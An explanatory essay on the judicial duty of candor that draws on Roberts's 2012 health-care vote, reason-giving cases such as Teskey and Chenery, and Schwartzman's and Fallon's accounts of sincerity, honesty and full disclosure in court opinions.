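# The duty of judicial candor and the sincerity of stated reasons

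## What judicial opinions are for, and what the law asks of the reasons in them

Judicial candor is judges' honesty and openness about the grounds of their decisions. Judges often publish opinions that set out the facts, the law and the reasoning that leads from them to the result. Many lawyers hold that judges have a duty of candor, which requires the stated reasoning to be what actually persuaded them. Others allow exceptions, for instance when an opinion has to hold a divided court together. The literature is mostly American and several decades old, but it has a new subject now that judges in several countries have begun to draft parts of their judgments with language models. A model can produce a verdict and a page of reasons for it, but those reasons may not describe what produced the verdict.

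A human case of this problem arose in 2012, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the individual mandate in President Obama's health care law, which required most Americans to carry insurance or pay a sum to the government. Chief Justice John Roberts cast the deciding vote to uphold it. In his published opinion, he reasoned that Congress could not impose the mandate under its power to regulate commerce but could under its power to tax, according to the summary in the ABA Journal's *Speculation Abounds on Supreme Court Leakers; Three Justices Mentioned*. Within days, Jan Crawford of CBS reported, citing unnamed insiders, that Roberts had first agreed that the mandate was unconstitutional, had assigned himself the majority opinion, and had changed his mind while writing it (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2012). Crawford could not establish why. She told CBS News that the conservative justices were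 "unsatisfied with his explanation".

Others supplied explanations for him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Questions about chief justice's health-care ruling could have lasting impact* read Crawford's report as suggesting that Roberts wanted to spare the Court partisan criticism, and noted that the report rested on two unnamed sources. WFAE (2012) carried a rival account, in which he weighed the historical consequences of striking down the law and the lack of any precedent for doing so. He may also have come to think the tax argument was right.

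### What an opinion does

In *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995), Patricia Wald, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, gave two main reasons why judges explain their decisions instead of simply decreeing results. First, federal judges are not elected, yet they tell elected leaders what to do, and explaining themselves is one of the few ways they can justify that power. Second, more than eight hundred federal judges are supposed to apply the same law in the same way, and nobody can check whether they do without knowing why each judge decided as they did.

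The losing party has the most immediate interest in the court's reasons. From a full opinion, the loser can see whether the court understood the argument and whether an appeal is worth the money. By Wald's account, in the year to September 1994 the federal appeals courts disposed of about three quarters of their cases by unpublished opinions, many only a few sentences long and most written by law clerks. She wrote that the loser learns from such an opinion that "You never had a real chance". A higher court needs the reasons too. If it knows only that the plaintiff lost, it cannot tell whether the trial judge misread a statute or disbelieved a witness, and it reviews those two things very differently.

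Later cases depend on the reasons even more, because in a common-law system the rule that binds later courts comes from the reasoning that supported the result. The Supreme Court of Canada observed in *R. v. Sheppard (C.)* (2002) that ordinary people also learn from reasoned decisions which rules will apply to them. The health care ruling shows how much the choice of ground can affect later litigation. Roberts had upheld the mandate as a tax, so opponents went back to court after Congress cut the payment to zero in 2017. They argued that the mandate had lost its only legal support because a payment that raises no money is not a tax. The Supreme Court dismissed that challenge in 2021 because the challengers lacked standing. But they could make the argument only because of the reasons Roberts had published, and his private motive in 2012 made no difference to it.

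Writing an opinion also affects the judge's own reasoning. Wald reported that judges sometimes change a rationale, or even the result, partway through a draft because "it just won't write". The judge discovers while drafting that an argument that sounded adequate in conference does not hold.

On a court with several judges, a majority opinion gives the court's reasoning. A federal appeals panel normally has three judges, so at least one other judge must join the author's reasoning for it to bind later cases. A judge who accepts the result but wants to give different or additional reasons writes a concurrence, and one who rejects the result writes a dissent. Dissenters sometimes agree with part of the main opinion's reasoning without joining it. In 2012 four dissenters agreed with Roberts that the commerce power did not support the mandate, but, as the ABA Journal noted, they did not join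 the section of his opinion that reached that conclusion, so the Court's view on commerce has to be put together from separate opinions.

### Justifying reasons, motivating reasons and causes

"The judge's reason" can mean several things, and arguments about candor go wrong when the speaker switches between these meanings. Philosophers of action have names for these distinctions.

A *justifying reason* is a consideration that supports the decision, regardless of who holds it or what produced the decision. In the health care case, it is the tax argument. Roberts pointed out that the tax authorities collect the payment and that for most people it costs less than insurance would. The dissenters answered that Congress had written a penalty and called it one. A reader can settle that dispute, if at all, by studying the statute and the precedents. If the argument is good, it supports the mandate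 even if Roberts never believed it.

A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which the decider actually based the decision, even if it is a poor one or rests on a mistake. According to the press, Roberts's could have been the soundness of the tax argument, the reputation of the Court, or the historical weight of striking down a landmark law. If the tax argument is what moved him, then his motivating reason and his published justification are the same, and there is nothing to complain of. Wald's remark about opinions that won't write makes this more plausible, since Roberts reportedly switched during the drafting.

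Separating the possible reasons for Roberts's vote is harder than the news stories implied. Roberts conceded in his opinion that the statute reads more naturally as a command to buy insurance than as a tax. He adopted the tax reading because an established doctrine tells courts to uphold a statute if an interpretation that would save it is fairly possible. A judge who dreads striking down a major law can therefore avoid doing so by applying a respectable legal rule. Roberts himself may not have known how much the doctrine and any such dread each influenced him.

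A *cause* is anything that produced the decision, including influences that the decider did not treat as reasons. The passage of Crawford's report reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *CBS* post is largely about causes. Crawford reported that outside pressure grew during the six weeks of drafting and that Roberts "almost certainly was aware of it". Some justices, including Clarence Thomas, avoid news articles about pending cases so that outside opinion won't influence them. Thomas is presumably guarding against an effect he might not notice, rather than the risk that he would cite an editorial as authority.

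The same newspaper column could have given Roberts his motivating reason or only helped cause his decision. If he read it and decided to uphold the law because the Court would otherwise suffer, the prospect of criticism was his motivating reason. But if the column made him uneasy, and he then reread the tax argument more generously and was convinced by it, the column was a cause and the tax argument was his motivating reason, which he reported accurately in his opinion. An outsider would see the same column, switch and opinion in both cases, though only in the first could anyone accuse him of hiding his reason.

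### The duty to give reasons

Many legal systems require courts to give reasons. They mainly require a justification that responds to the parties, and a judge can usually provide one without revealing a motive.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing and does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights has read a duty to give them into it. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a Spanish appeal court had ruled against a tenant without addressing the plea that the landlord had sued too late. The Court found a violation because that plea could have decided the case. It also held that a court need not answer every argument, and that how much detail it must give depends on the kind of decision. In *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), it held that an appeal court may often endorse the reasons of the court below. The test is whether a court gave reasons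 that address the decisive points, so a judgment could pass even if the judges had a quite different motive for it.

English law reached a similar position through appeals. In *Flannery v. Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the trial judge had preferred one side's expert witness without explaining why. Three years later, in *English v. Emery Reimbold & Strick*, the same court recommended a cheaper remedy, in which the appeal judges may invite the trial judge to supply the missing reasons. This practice assumes that a judge can and will later report the thinking that led to the decision.

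Canadian judges have been more suspicious of reasons added after a decision. In *Sheppard*, the trial judge gave essentially one sentence of reasons for convicting a man of possessing stolen windows, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial. The Court considered whether an appeal court could review the conviction properly. It did not treat every failure to explain as enough to overturn a conviction, since "Poor reasons may coincide with a just result."

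In *R. v. Teskey (L.M.)* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a judge's reasons were connected to the verdict, not just whether he had given any. An Alberta judge convicted Leo Teskey of aggravated assault and two other offences, promised written reasons shortly, and produced them more than eleven months later. By then Teskey had appealed, and the Court of Appeal had just remarked on the missing reasons. The majority held that a judge's reasons are presumed to reflect the reasoning that led to the decision. An appellant can rebut that presumption with cogent evidence that a reasonable person would see the reasons as an after-the-fact justification. The majority relied on the delay together with other circumstances. The judge had struggled for months to reach a verdict, said immediately after announcing it that he was willing to reconsider it, ignored repeated requests for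 reasons, and then wrote reasons that discussed events long after the verdict. The evidence also required detailed analysis before anyone could convict. The Court set the convictions aside and ordered a new trial, with three judges dissenting.

*Teskey* matters for the whole subject because the majority cared about the judge's motivating reasons and enforced that concern without asking the judge about them. They found that a reasonable observer could no longer trust that the written reasons had led to the verdict, but they did not find that the reasons were bad or that the judge had lied.

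American federal law imposes no general duty to write opinions, though particular rules require findings of fact after a trial without a jury and a statement of reasons at sentencing. The Supreme Court almost never explains why it agrees or refuses to hear a case. In *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), Richard Fallon, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, found no federal constitutional or statutory provision that states a duty of candor, no leading judicial opinion that develops it, and no civil or criminal penalty for breaching it.

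Fallon nevertheless concluded that judges have a legal duty of candor. He draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that the basic rules of a legal system exist because officials accept them in practice. Fallon argues that American judges accept that they must not lie to their readers or deliberately mislead them, and he cites as evidence their protests when they think a colleague has done so. To answer the objection that a duty without a sanction is no duty, he imagines a judge who never reads the briefs and has her clerks devise a legal rationale for rulings she has already made. There may be no penalty for her either, yet hardly anyone would say that she had fulfilled her legal duties. The example answers the objection but does less to settle what the duty requires, since judges who all condemn lying may still disagree about how much they may leave out. Fallon also limits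 the duty to cases in which judges purport to give reasons or must give them, so a court that is free to decide without giving reasons does not breach it by staying silent.

### The bar on questioning judges

Enforcing a duty on judges to publish their real reasons would require some way of finding out what those reasons were. The law mostly forbids the most direct way, which is to ask the judges.

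In *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), an estate dispute, one question was what an earlier judgment had decided, and the judge who gave it testified about that years later. The Supreme Court held that such testimony was inadmissible. In a passage that the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2012) later quoted, it reasoned that a judgment is "a solemn record" and that a judge's oral testimony about "what he had in mind" should never overthrow or limit it. The Court was concerned with finality, because winning parties could not rely on a judgment if the judge's recollection could reopen the case.

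*United States v. Morgan* (1941) is the more famous authority, although it was not about a judge. The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents sued, and a trial court let them question him at length about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that examining a judge like this would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that the Secretary's proceeding resembled a judge's closely enough to deserve the same respect. His argument thus assumed that judges were protected, and he supported that premise with little more than a reference to *Fayerweather*.

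Massachusetts has since extended the protection to investigations of the judge. In 2010 a district attorney complained to the state's Commission on Judicial Conduct that Judge Raymond Dougan had repeatedly disregarded the law, and the commission subpoenaed Dougan. In *In the Matter of Enforcement of a Subpoena*, the state's highest court recognized an absolute privilege for a judge's thought processes. According to the ABA Journal's *Mind Reading*, investigators could ask about police testimony, bail and sentencing decisions, but could not ask what Dougan had been thinking or see his notes and diaries. The Massachusetts Court System's *Section 527. Judicial deliberation privilege* (2025), part of the state's current guide to evidence, still treats the privilege as absolute. The body charged with disciplining judges therefore cannot compel the evidence that would most directly show a false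 statement of reasons.

### What courts demand of agencies

Judges have been stricter about other officials' reasons than about their own. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganization, because courts had long forbidden such conduct by people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that the earlier cases did not establish so broad a rule. The commission's lawyers then defended the order by citing the agency's experience of what managers do during reorganizations. Frankfurter, writing for the Court, refused to consider this reason because an agency's order must be judged on the grounds the agency itself gave. The case went back to the commission, which adopted the lawyers' reason as its own, and in 1947 the Court upheld the same result.

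*Chenery* is consistent with *Morgan*. Because a court will not look into the official's mind, it holds the official to the written reasons. Those reasons could still be a pretext, a problem the Court faced in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support his choice, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared to be contrived. The majority accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one, but concluded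 that here the stated one did not explain the decision. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate rationale.

The author of the majority opinion was Chief Justice Roberts.

No comparable rule protects a litigant from a judge's contrived reason. An appeal court may affirm a lower court's judgment on a ground the lower judge never mentioned, or even rejected. Frankfurter defended this difference between courts and agencies in *Chenery*. He wrote that it would be wasteful to send a case back so that a judge could reach the same result for a reason the higher court can state itself, since the higher court has full authority to decide questions of law. But a court that supplied an agency's missing reason would be making a policy choice that belongs to the agency. He added that an appeal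 court likewise cannot find a fact that only a jury may find.

This defense is good within limits, and it implies that the original decider's reasons matter when the law entrusts the decision to that decider's judgment, whether the decider is a judge or an agency. Trial judges make many decisions of this kind, such as which witness to believe or what sentence to choose within a range. In *Teskey*, for example, guilt depended on weighing evidence, and the appeal judges were in no position to reweigh it and supply the missing reasoning themselves.

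The defense is weakest for a supreme court, because no higher court can substitute a better ground. Fallon observes that the justices have no strict obligation to follow precedent and must often choose between methods of interpretation that lead to different results. That choice looks much like an agency's discretion. If *Chenery*'s logic applies to it, the justices' own reasons matter, and a sound argument that someone else could have made cannot replace them.

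The remaining argument is that questioning judges about their reasons would threaten their independence. Every case has a loser, and many losers would want to cross-examine the judge. Judges who expected this might start deciding cases with the cross-examination in mind. The danger is real, but Frankfurter's opinion in *Morgan* gave the Secretary of Agriculture the same protection, and courts still blocked the census question. Ross never testified either, because the Supreme Court blocked his deposition. The case against him came from documents. A court may look behind the official record to obtain such documents when there is a strong showing of bad faith. Judges leave drafts and conference notes too, but these usually stay private for years or decades, and no litigant can demand them.

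Concerns about proof, finality and independence are decent grounds for giving litigants a remedy against an agency's pretext but not against a judge's. None of them implies that a judge may be less honest than a cabinet secretary. If anything, Wald's starting point suggests that the judge should be more honest, since a president can dismiss the secretary, while a federal judge keeps the office for life and has little besides the published reasons to justify holding it.

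## Sincerity, honesty and full disclosure

A judge can deceive readers by making a false statement or by making true statements that leave something out. People who call for judicial honesty may be objecting to either. Some also want the judge to disclose everything that influenced the decision, even if omitting it would deceive no one. An opinion can meet one of these demands and fail another, so the charge that a judge lacked candor is unclear unless the critic says what she should have done.

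### Saying what one believes

In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, started with sincerity, the narrowest demand. He defined a speaker as sincere if and only if she intends to say what she says and believes it. Each of these two conditions can hold or fail, which gives four cases.

| | She believes p | She does not believe p |
|---|---|---|
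| **She intends to say p** | Sincere | Insincere |
| **She does not intend to say p** | Neither | Neither |

The top row covers ordinary truthfulness and ordinary lying, and the bottom row covers slips. Schwartzman imagines someone who believes that Justice X is always right and Justice Y always wrong. In a heated argument, she mixes up the names and says that X is always wrong. She does not believe what she said, but she was mistaken rather than insincere, because she did not mean to misrepresent her view. A slip can also reveal what the speaker believes. A judge who means to call a witness confused might blurt out that the witness lied, which is what she privately thinks. Her words match her belief, but she was not being sincere, because she did not mean to say them.

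Judges revise their opinions, so few slips reach print, though a typist can still omit a "not". The bottom row matters mostly because it implies something about the top row, namely that only a speaker who means to say something can be sincere or insincere in saying it.

This standard of sincerity is undemanding. A judge who misreads a statute in good faith is sincere, because her belief need not be true. She can also be sincere while having doubts. Schwartzman sets aside the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's ideal of sincerity as "singleness of mind" and assumes for simplicity that people know what they believe.

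The definition also applies to one statement at a time, but an opinion contains many. Schwartzman saw that if a judge had to give only one sincere and sufficient reason, she could hide it among others that she thinks worthless. He therefore added that she may assert only reasons she believes sufficient, although she may discuss others without adopting them. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. In *United States v. Comstock* (2010), the Supreme Court relied on five considerations together, and a judge could honestly think that none of them would have been enough alone. The obvious fix is to treat the combination as a single reason.

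### Two meanings of candor

Candor requires sincerity and some disclosure, but lawyers disagree about how much disclosure. Schwartzman found two definitions in use. Under candor as honesty, a judge is candid if and only if she discloses enough to avoid knowingly misleading others about the decision. Under candor as full disclosure, she is candid if and only if she reveals everything she believes is relevant to it.

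He traced candor as honesty to David Shapiro, whose 1987 article is the classic defense of judicial candor. Shapiro's wording varied. In a line quoted in Scott Altman's *Beyond Candor* (1990), Shapiro required only sincerity, writing that a judge "fulfills any requirement of candor when he believes what he is saying". Elsewhere he also condemned omissions that a judge knows will leave a false impression. The full-disclosure definition came from Scott Idleman, who thinks judges should sometimes be less than candid.

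A story about Saint Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, shows that a statement can be sincere without being honest. He was rowing on a river when his persecutors came rowing the other way and, not recognizing him, asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. He meant what he said and believed it, so he was sincere. But he knew they would think he was talking about someone else, and he relied on that, so he failed the test of honesty. He also failed the test of full disclosure. Most people will be glad that he got away, but whether he misled his pursuers is a separate question from whether he was right to do so.

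Schwartzman's other test case is a hypothetical appeal. Judge J sits with judges K and L, and all three agree on who should win. J believes that either of two legal reasons, R1 or R2, would justify that result on its own. He prefers R1 because it would extend the law in a direction he likes. K and L prefer R2 and think R1 is legally wrong. J writes the court's opinion, resting it on R2 so that all three can sign, and never mentions R1.

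J is sincere because he believes that R2 is enough. Schwartzman also considers him honest, since leaving out R1 does not mislead the public about "the reason for the court's judgment". But J does not meet the standard of full disclosure, because he thinks R1 is relevant and does not disclose it.

Schwartzman doubts that ordinary usage can settle whether J is candid, and proposes asking instead what judges must disclose and whether they must be sincere about it. On his account, J has fulfilled his duty, which comes from what courts owe the people they coerce. J could also publish R1 in a concurrence, and later lawyers might learn from it, but his duty doesn't require him to.

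A duty of full disclosure would be very burdensome for judges. Shapiro warned that readers could demand deeper explanations indefinitely. Fallon estimates that if the justices in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, had felt obliged to disclose everything, they would have needed nine opinions, many of them very long. Idleman pointed out that even a judge's insults to colleagues would count as relevant, since they help lawyers understand the dynamics within the court. Schwartzman replied that no defender of candor has any reason to want such a rule.

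That reply answers the insults but not the more modest demand that judges disclose the considerations that actually persuaded them. In 1990, Altman described a consensus among academic commentators that judges should become aware of "the real reasons for their decisions" and disclose them.

Real judges rarely leave a record as clear as J's. In a talk on the same subject, Schwartzman applied his definitions to Justice Lewis Powell, using an episode from John Jeffries's biography of him. The Supreme Court was working on *Bakke*, its first major case on affirmative action in university admissions, and Justice Harry Blackmun took months to decide whether to join Powell's opinion. Meanwhile, Blackmun wrote the Court's opinion in a tax case, *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States*. Powell agreed with the result but said privately that he would have fired a law-firm associate for such work. He joined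 the opinion anyway, telling a clerk that "we don't want to upset Harry in Bakke".

Powell may have disliked only the style of Blackmun's opinion. Or he may have rejected its reasoning and signed to keep Blackmun's goodwill, which Schwartzman says would violate the principle of sincerity. Or he may have found the reasoning sufficient but preferred another ground, which would make him sincere but not fully candid. Schwartzman thinks no litigant could have complained in that case. Powell's remark to the clerk doesn't show which account is right, because he could have wanted to please Blackmun in all three cases.

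### Fallon's minimum and his ideal

Fallon sorts theories of candor by whether a critic needs to know what was in the judge's mind. Under a *subjective* conception, whether a judge was candid depends on what that particular judge thought or believed. Schwartzman's two definitions are both subjective, since one depends on what the judge knows will mislead and the other on what she believes is relevant.

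An *objective* conception measures the judge against an outside standard, whatever she believed. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld racially segregated railroad cars and denied that the law marked Black passengers as inferior. The justices may have believed this. A critic with an objective conception can still fault them for failing to ask questions that any honest inquiry would have raised. Fallon sees the appeal of this conception, but he warns against using the word "candor" to cover every virtue of a good judge. A judge who reasons badly deserves criticism, though not necessarily for a lack of candor.

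Fallon's own theory is a *hybrid*, with subjective and objective elements, and it has two levels. At the lower level are three obligations, and a judge who breaches any of them has done something seriously wrong:

- She must believe her arguments. When she writes for herself alone, she may use only arguments she thinks valid. The standard is somewhat looser for joint opinions, but an opinion she signs must still contain arguments that she thinks can support the result.
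- She must not deliberately mislead her readers, or assert anything that she knows is likely to mislead them.
- She must try conscientiously to make her reasoning intelligible, so that a reasonable reader who knows the law can see how she could have thought her reasons adequate.

Even the duty to be intelligible is ultimately subjective. It sets an objective target, a reasonable reader's understanding, but requires only that the judge honestly try to reach it.

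The upper level is an ideal that good judges often fall short of. An ideally candid judge would search hard for the weaknesses in her own position and set out her full reasoning from legal premises to conclusion, including any moral or policy judgment that played a part in it. She would not have to report every passing thought, such as finding one of the lawyers obnoxious, if she had put it aside as irrelevant.

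Fallon tests the scheme on a judge whose entire explanation is "Plaintiff wins because Marbury v. Madison so dictates." *Marbury* is the 1803 case that established the power of American courts to refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes. Assume the judge is sincere. If the only dispute is whether courts have that power, any lawyer will understand her. But if neither side thought *Marbury* relevant enough to cite, the sentence will baffle them. She ought to realize this, and if she made no effort to explain herself, she has breached her duty to be intelligible. If *Marbury*'s relevance is debatable but a lawyer can see how someone might think it controls, she meets her obligations but falls far short of the ideal.

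Justice Byron White's opinion in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989) came close to the baffling version. White cast the deciding vote on whether Congress could expose states to certain lawsuits in federal court. On the constitutional question, he wrote that he agreed with Justice William Brennan's conclusion, "although I do not agree with much of his reasoning". He did not explain which parts he rejected or what he would put in their place. He was probably sincere, but readers still could not tell why he thought Congress had the power.

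Fallon then supposes that the judge in the *Marbury* example thought the arguments evenly balanced and felt free to choose between them, so that *Marbury* "dictates" the result only because she decided to write that it does. Her sentence would be literally false, but Fallon would normally not fault her for it, provided she was not trying to deceive, because lawyers do not read such sentences literally. He quotes Chief Justice William Rehnquist's observation that courts often regard a case as "controlled" by precedent even when they know that others could reasonably disagree. For the same reason, he does not fault Brennan for writing in *Craig v. Boren* (1976) that earlier cases had established a particular test for sex discrimination, although none had explicitly stated it.

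He admits that this makes the ban on misleading readers partly circular. Whether an opinion misleads them depends on what they expect, and they expect whatever judges usually do. If every judge overstated the force of precedent, experienced lawyers would learn to discount it, and by this test no judge would be misleading them. But a newcomer, or a litigant without a lawyer, would still believe the overstatement.

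Fallon's hardest case is a justice who changes methods without explaining why. In *Clinton v. New York* (1998), Justice John Paul Stevens relied on the Constitution's text and the compromises that produced it to strike down a law that let the president cancel individual items in a spending bill. In other cases he followed precedent even when dissenters argued that it contradicted the Constitution's original meaning. Fallon "reluctantly" concludes that a justice can do this without breaching an obligation, because she may honestly believe that any accepted type of legal argument is enough by itself, although the ideal of candor requires her to explain the choice. Fallon is right to be reluctant. If a justice relies on text and history in one case but not in another, something else led her to rely on them the first time, and readers never learn what it was.

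### "Enough to justify it" and "why I decided"

When a judge writes that the plaintiff wins *because* of some rule, she may mean that the rule is enough to justify the result (a claim of sufficiency) or that the rule is why she decided as she did (a claim of motive). She may believe only one of these claims, so the result of the sincerity test can depend on which one she is making.

Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant, and the judge decides to rule for the tenant before looking at the law because she thinks the landlord is a bully. She then discovers that the landlord gave twenty-eight days' notice where the statute requires thirty, and she believes that this defeats the claim. She can sincerely write that a short notice cannot support an eviction, but she would be lying if she wrote that the short notice persuaded her to rule for the tenant. The ordinary case is more difficult, because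 she writes only about the notice and her readers conclude that it persuaded her. She has stated nothing false, and whether she has been honest depends on what she knew her readers would infer.

It also matters what she would have done if the notice had been in order. She might have ruled for the landlord, even if she disliked that result. In that case the defect contributed to her decision, because she would not have ruled for the tenant without a sound legal ground. The judges Wald described, who give up a result because the opinion "won't write", work this way. Another judge would have ruled for the tenant anyway, stretching some other rule if necessary, so the defect made no difference to the result. Both judges could publish the same paragraph and sincerely believe that the defect was enough to justify the ruling.

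Fallon's minimum obligations mostly concern the claim of sufficiency. A judge must disclose a moral or policy view if she thinks her legal reasons would be inadequate without it, because readers are "entitled to assume that she believed her stated reasons legally sufficient". If she thinks the legal reasons are adequate by themselves, she need not disclose her moral views, even if others suspect that those views really explain her decision. By this standard, the eviction judge has done nothing seriously wrong, though she falls short of the ideal, under which judges disclose the considerations that influenced them.

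Schwartzman's position is harder to classify. His principle requires a judge to publish a reason that she believes sufficient, and the eviction judge has done that. But he writes that publication is valuable because it lets the public examine the "actual grounds" of a decision. In the everyday sense, her actual ground may have been her dislike of the landlord, which the public could not discover by studying the law of notice. If "actual grounds" means whatever moved the judge, his principle is too weak to ensure their disclosure. If it means only the grounds she is prepared to defend, the principle is strong enough, but it offers no protection against a hidden motive.

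The same ambiguity affects Schwartzman's verdict on Judge J. The three judges agreed on R2, so the opinion accurately states the *court's* reason. But J found R1 more compelling, so a reader who took his signature as a report of what chiefly moved him would be misled. Schwartzman can call J honest because people usually read a joint opinion as the work of the court. That defense isn't available to a judge who sits alone, as the eviction judge does.

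Schwartzman and Fallon rely mainly on their understanding of legal practice to argue about which claim readers take a judge to be making, and the other evidence is mixed.

Judges often describe opinions as accounts of how they decided. In MinnPost's *Why judges write opinions* (2014), a judge recalls one lengthy decision and tells lay readers that such decisions "carefully explain how they reached their conclusion". The Supreme Court of Canada relies on the same understanding in *Teskey* when it presumes that a judge's reasons reflect the reasoning that led to the verdict.

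Litigants plainly want more than the result. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, reported in 1985 that her court offered parties an immediate decision if they would give up their right to an opinion. No litigant had accepted in nearly five years. She wrote that the parties, particularly the losers, "want to know the reason why". This is decent evidence that litigants value reasons, but it does not show whether a loser wants to know what was wrong with his case or why the judges actually decided against him.

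The reaction to Chief Justice Roberts's health care opinion is ambiguous for a similar reason. Hageman writes in *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning* that commentators who attributed his vote to concern for his own legacy and the Court's meant this sometimes as an accusation and sometimes as praise. The accusers may have thought he misreported his motive, or they may only have thought the motive improper, in which case disclosing it would not have satisfied them. Hageman holds that extralegal reasons require a legal justification "and no more", so the judge is answerable only for the claim that the legal justification is sufficient.

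Some critics of *Bush v. Gore*, the 2000 decision that ended the Florida recount, argued that the majority did not believe the equal-protection argument on which it relied. If they were right, those justices did not even think their stated reasons were sufficient to justify the result, and no convention about how lawyers read opinions would excuse that insincerity.

In the census case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated an agency's stated reason as a claim about its motive. Four justices dissented on that point, but Thorlin observes in *Can Agencies Lie?* that they stopped just short of declaring pretextual explanations acceptable.

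Practicing lawyers have reason to care about both claims. A later court bound by the eviction ruling must apply the rule about short notices, whatever the judge thought of the landlord. A lawyer with a case before the same judge next month also needs to predict how she will rule, and her motive is more useful for that. If she rules against landlords she dislikes, a lawyer who trusts her written opinions will waste time counting days of notice. Judges also follow some constitutional doctrines far more reliably than others, and *On the Importance of Being Earnest* (Krotoszynski, 2022) associates sincere reason-giving with doctrines that actually constrain judges.

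The answer therefore depends on who is reading. Fallon's reasonable reader knows the conventions of legal argument and will not assume that a sound legal ground was also the judge's motive. The losing landlord does not know them, and the judge in MinnPost has told people like him that an opinion explains how the judge reached the conclusion. A judge who writes for the losing party, and knows how he will understand her, cannot defend herself by saying that a lawyer would have read her more carefully. She can avoid misleading him by writing plainly that the notice was two days short and that this is enough to decide the case.

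## Why judges might owe their real reasons

A judge who dislikes a landlord can publish a sound legal ground for ruling against him and keep her dislike to herself. Whether she has wronged anyone depends on why judges owe reasons. David Shapiro defended candor by appealing to its good effects, and Schwartzman by appealing to what a court owes the people it coerces. Others argue that lying to citizens is wrong, or rely on John Rawls's idea that people should know the terms on which officials govern them. These arguments support duties of different strengths, and it is hard to show from any of them that judges must reveal why they decided as they did.

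### Shapiro's argument from consequences

Shapiro's 1987 article, *In Defense of Judicial Candor*, asks who would be "Grinch-like enough to argue for lack of candor". As Fallon presents it, Shapiro's argument starts from everyone's interest in not being deceived, for which Shapiro drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. That interest is more pressing when the speaker can use the force of the state. If a court lies to a litigant, he cannot stop dealing with it as he could with a neighbor who lied to him.

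Shapiro claimed that candor has two main benefits, restraining judges and sustaining trust in them. It restrains them because a judge who must state her real reason cannot comfortably act on one she would be ashamed to publish. Schwartzman quotes a similar test that Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, once proposed, under which a decision is principled only if the judge could truthfully state its ground in public without nearly the whole profession condemning it. The statement must be truthful because a good lawyer can find a respectable argument for either side of most contested appeals, so a judge who may publish arguments she does not believe has little to fear from publication.

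Shapiro defended candor as a general rule against the objection that it may do more harm than good in a particular case. "Perhaps I am arguing for nothing more than a species of rule-utilitarianism," he wrote, meaning the view that people should follow the rules whose general observance has the best results. He gave heavy weight to considerations that may not be evident in a single case but become important cumulatively. A judge who shades one opinion can see the quarrel it prevents, but she can hardly see its small contribution to public cynicism or to her own habit of shading opinions. Other judges making the same calculation will leave out these harms too, even as they accumulate across many cases.

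Critics of rule-utilitarianism call it rule worship. If only consequences matter, why should a judge obey a rule against deception when she has counted the hidden costs and still finds that deception would do more good? The best reply is that judges who think they have found such a case will often be mistaken, and their deception will hide the mistake from anyone who could correct it. This supports a strong presumption against deception, though not an absolute ban. Shapiro did not claim a ban either, but thought that in a society that aspires to be just, a judge should very rarely have reason to feel compelled to lie.

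The claim about trust is weaker than the claim about restraint, because an undiscovered lie does not reduce trust. There is also little evidence for it. Krotoszynski asserts that people are far more likely to accept unwelcome judgments when judges give their actual reasons, and cites Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). But Tyler's finding, as Krotoszynski reports it, is that people accept adverse decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair, and an insincere opinion can make a procedure look fair. Critics accused the majority in *Bush v. Gore* of not believing its own argument, yet a 2007 study by the political scientist James Gibson, cited by Schwartzman, concluded that the case had not undermined confidence in the Court. One case involving a long-established court cannot refute the claim about trust, but the claim would lead one to expect a different result.

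A different account of trust avoids this problem. Paul Miller, in *Political Trust, Public Justification, and Judicial Office*, argues that every public office in a democracy carries an obligation of trust because it gives someone discretionary power to use for public purposes. The obligation exists whether or not the public actually trusts the person in office. Citizens rarely know judges personally, have incomplete information about them, and depend heavily on their good faith because judicial discretion can be abused. On this account, a judge who deceives her readers betrays their trust even if nobody finds out and surveys show no change in public trust. This is a better argument for candor, but it no longer relies on the consequences of deception.

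Schwartzman objects more generally to arguments like Shapiro's. He grants that if a rule of candor produced the best results, following it would probably be justified. But people ordinarily treat truthfulness as a limit on what one may do in pursuit of good results, not just as a way to get them, and he wants an account of judicial sincerity that explains this.

### The wrong of lying to citizens

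Fallon offers a more direct explanation. Citizens of a democracy regard themselves as partners in governing and regard officials, including judges, as their servants. An official who lies to them or manipulates them treats them as subjects. This is wrong even if they never find out. Fallon thinks the wrong is serious enough that any plausible conception of judicial candor must forbid lies and deliberate attempts to mislead, except perhaps in extreme cases.

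One could reply that a judge's job in writing an opinion is perhaps to present the best case for the court's decision, not to report her own beliefs. A defense lawyer can argue for acquittal without believing her client is innocent, and nobody calls her a liar, because everyone knows her job is to present the best case for one side.

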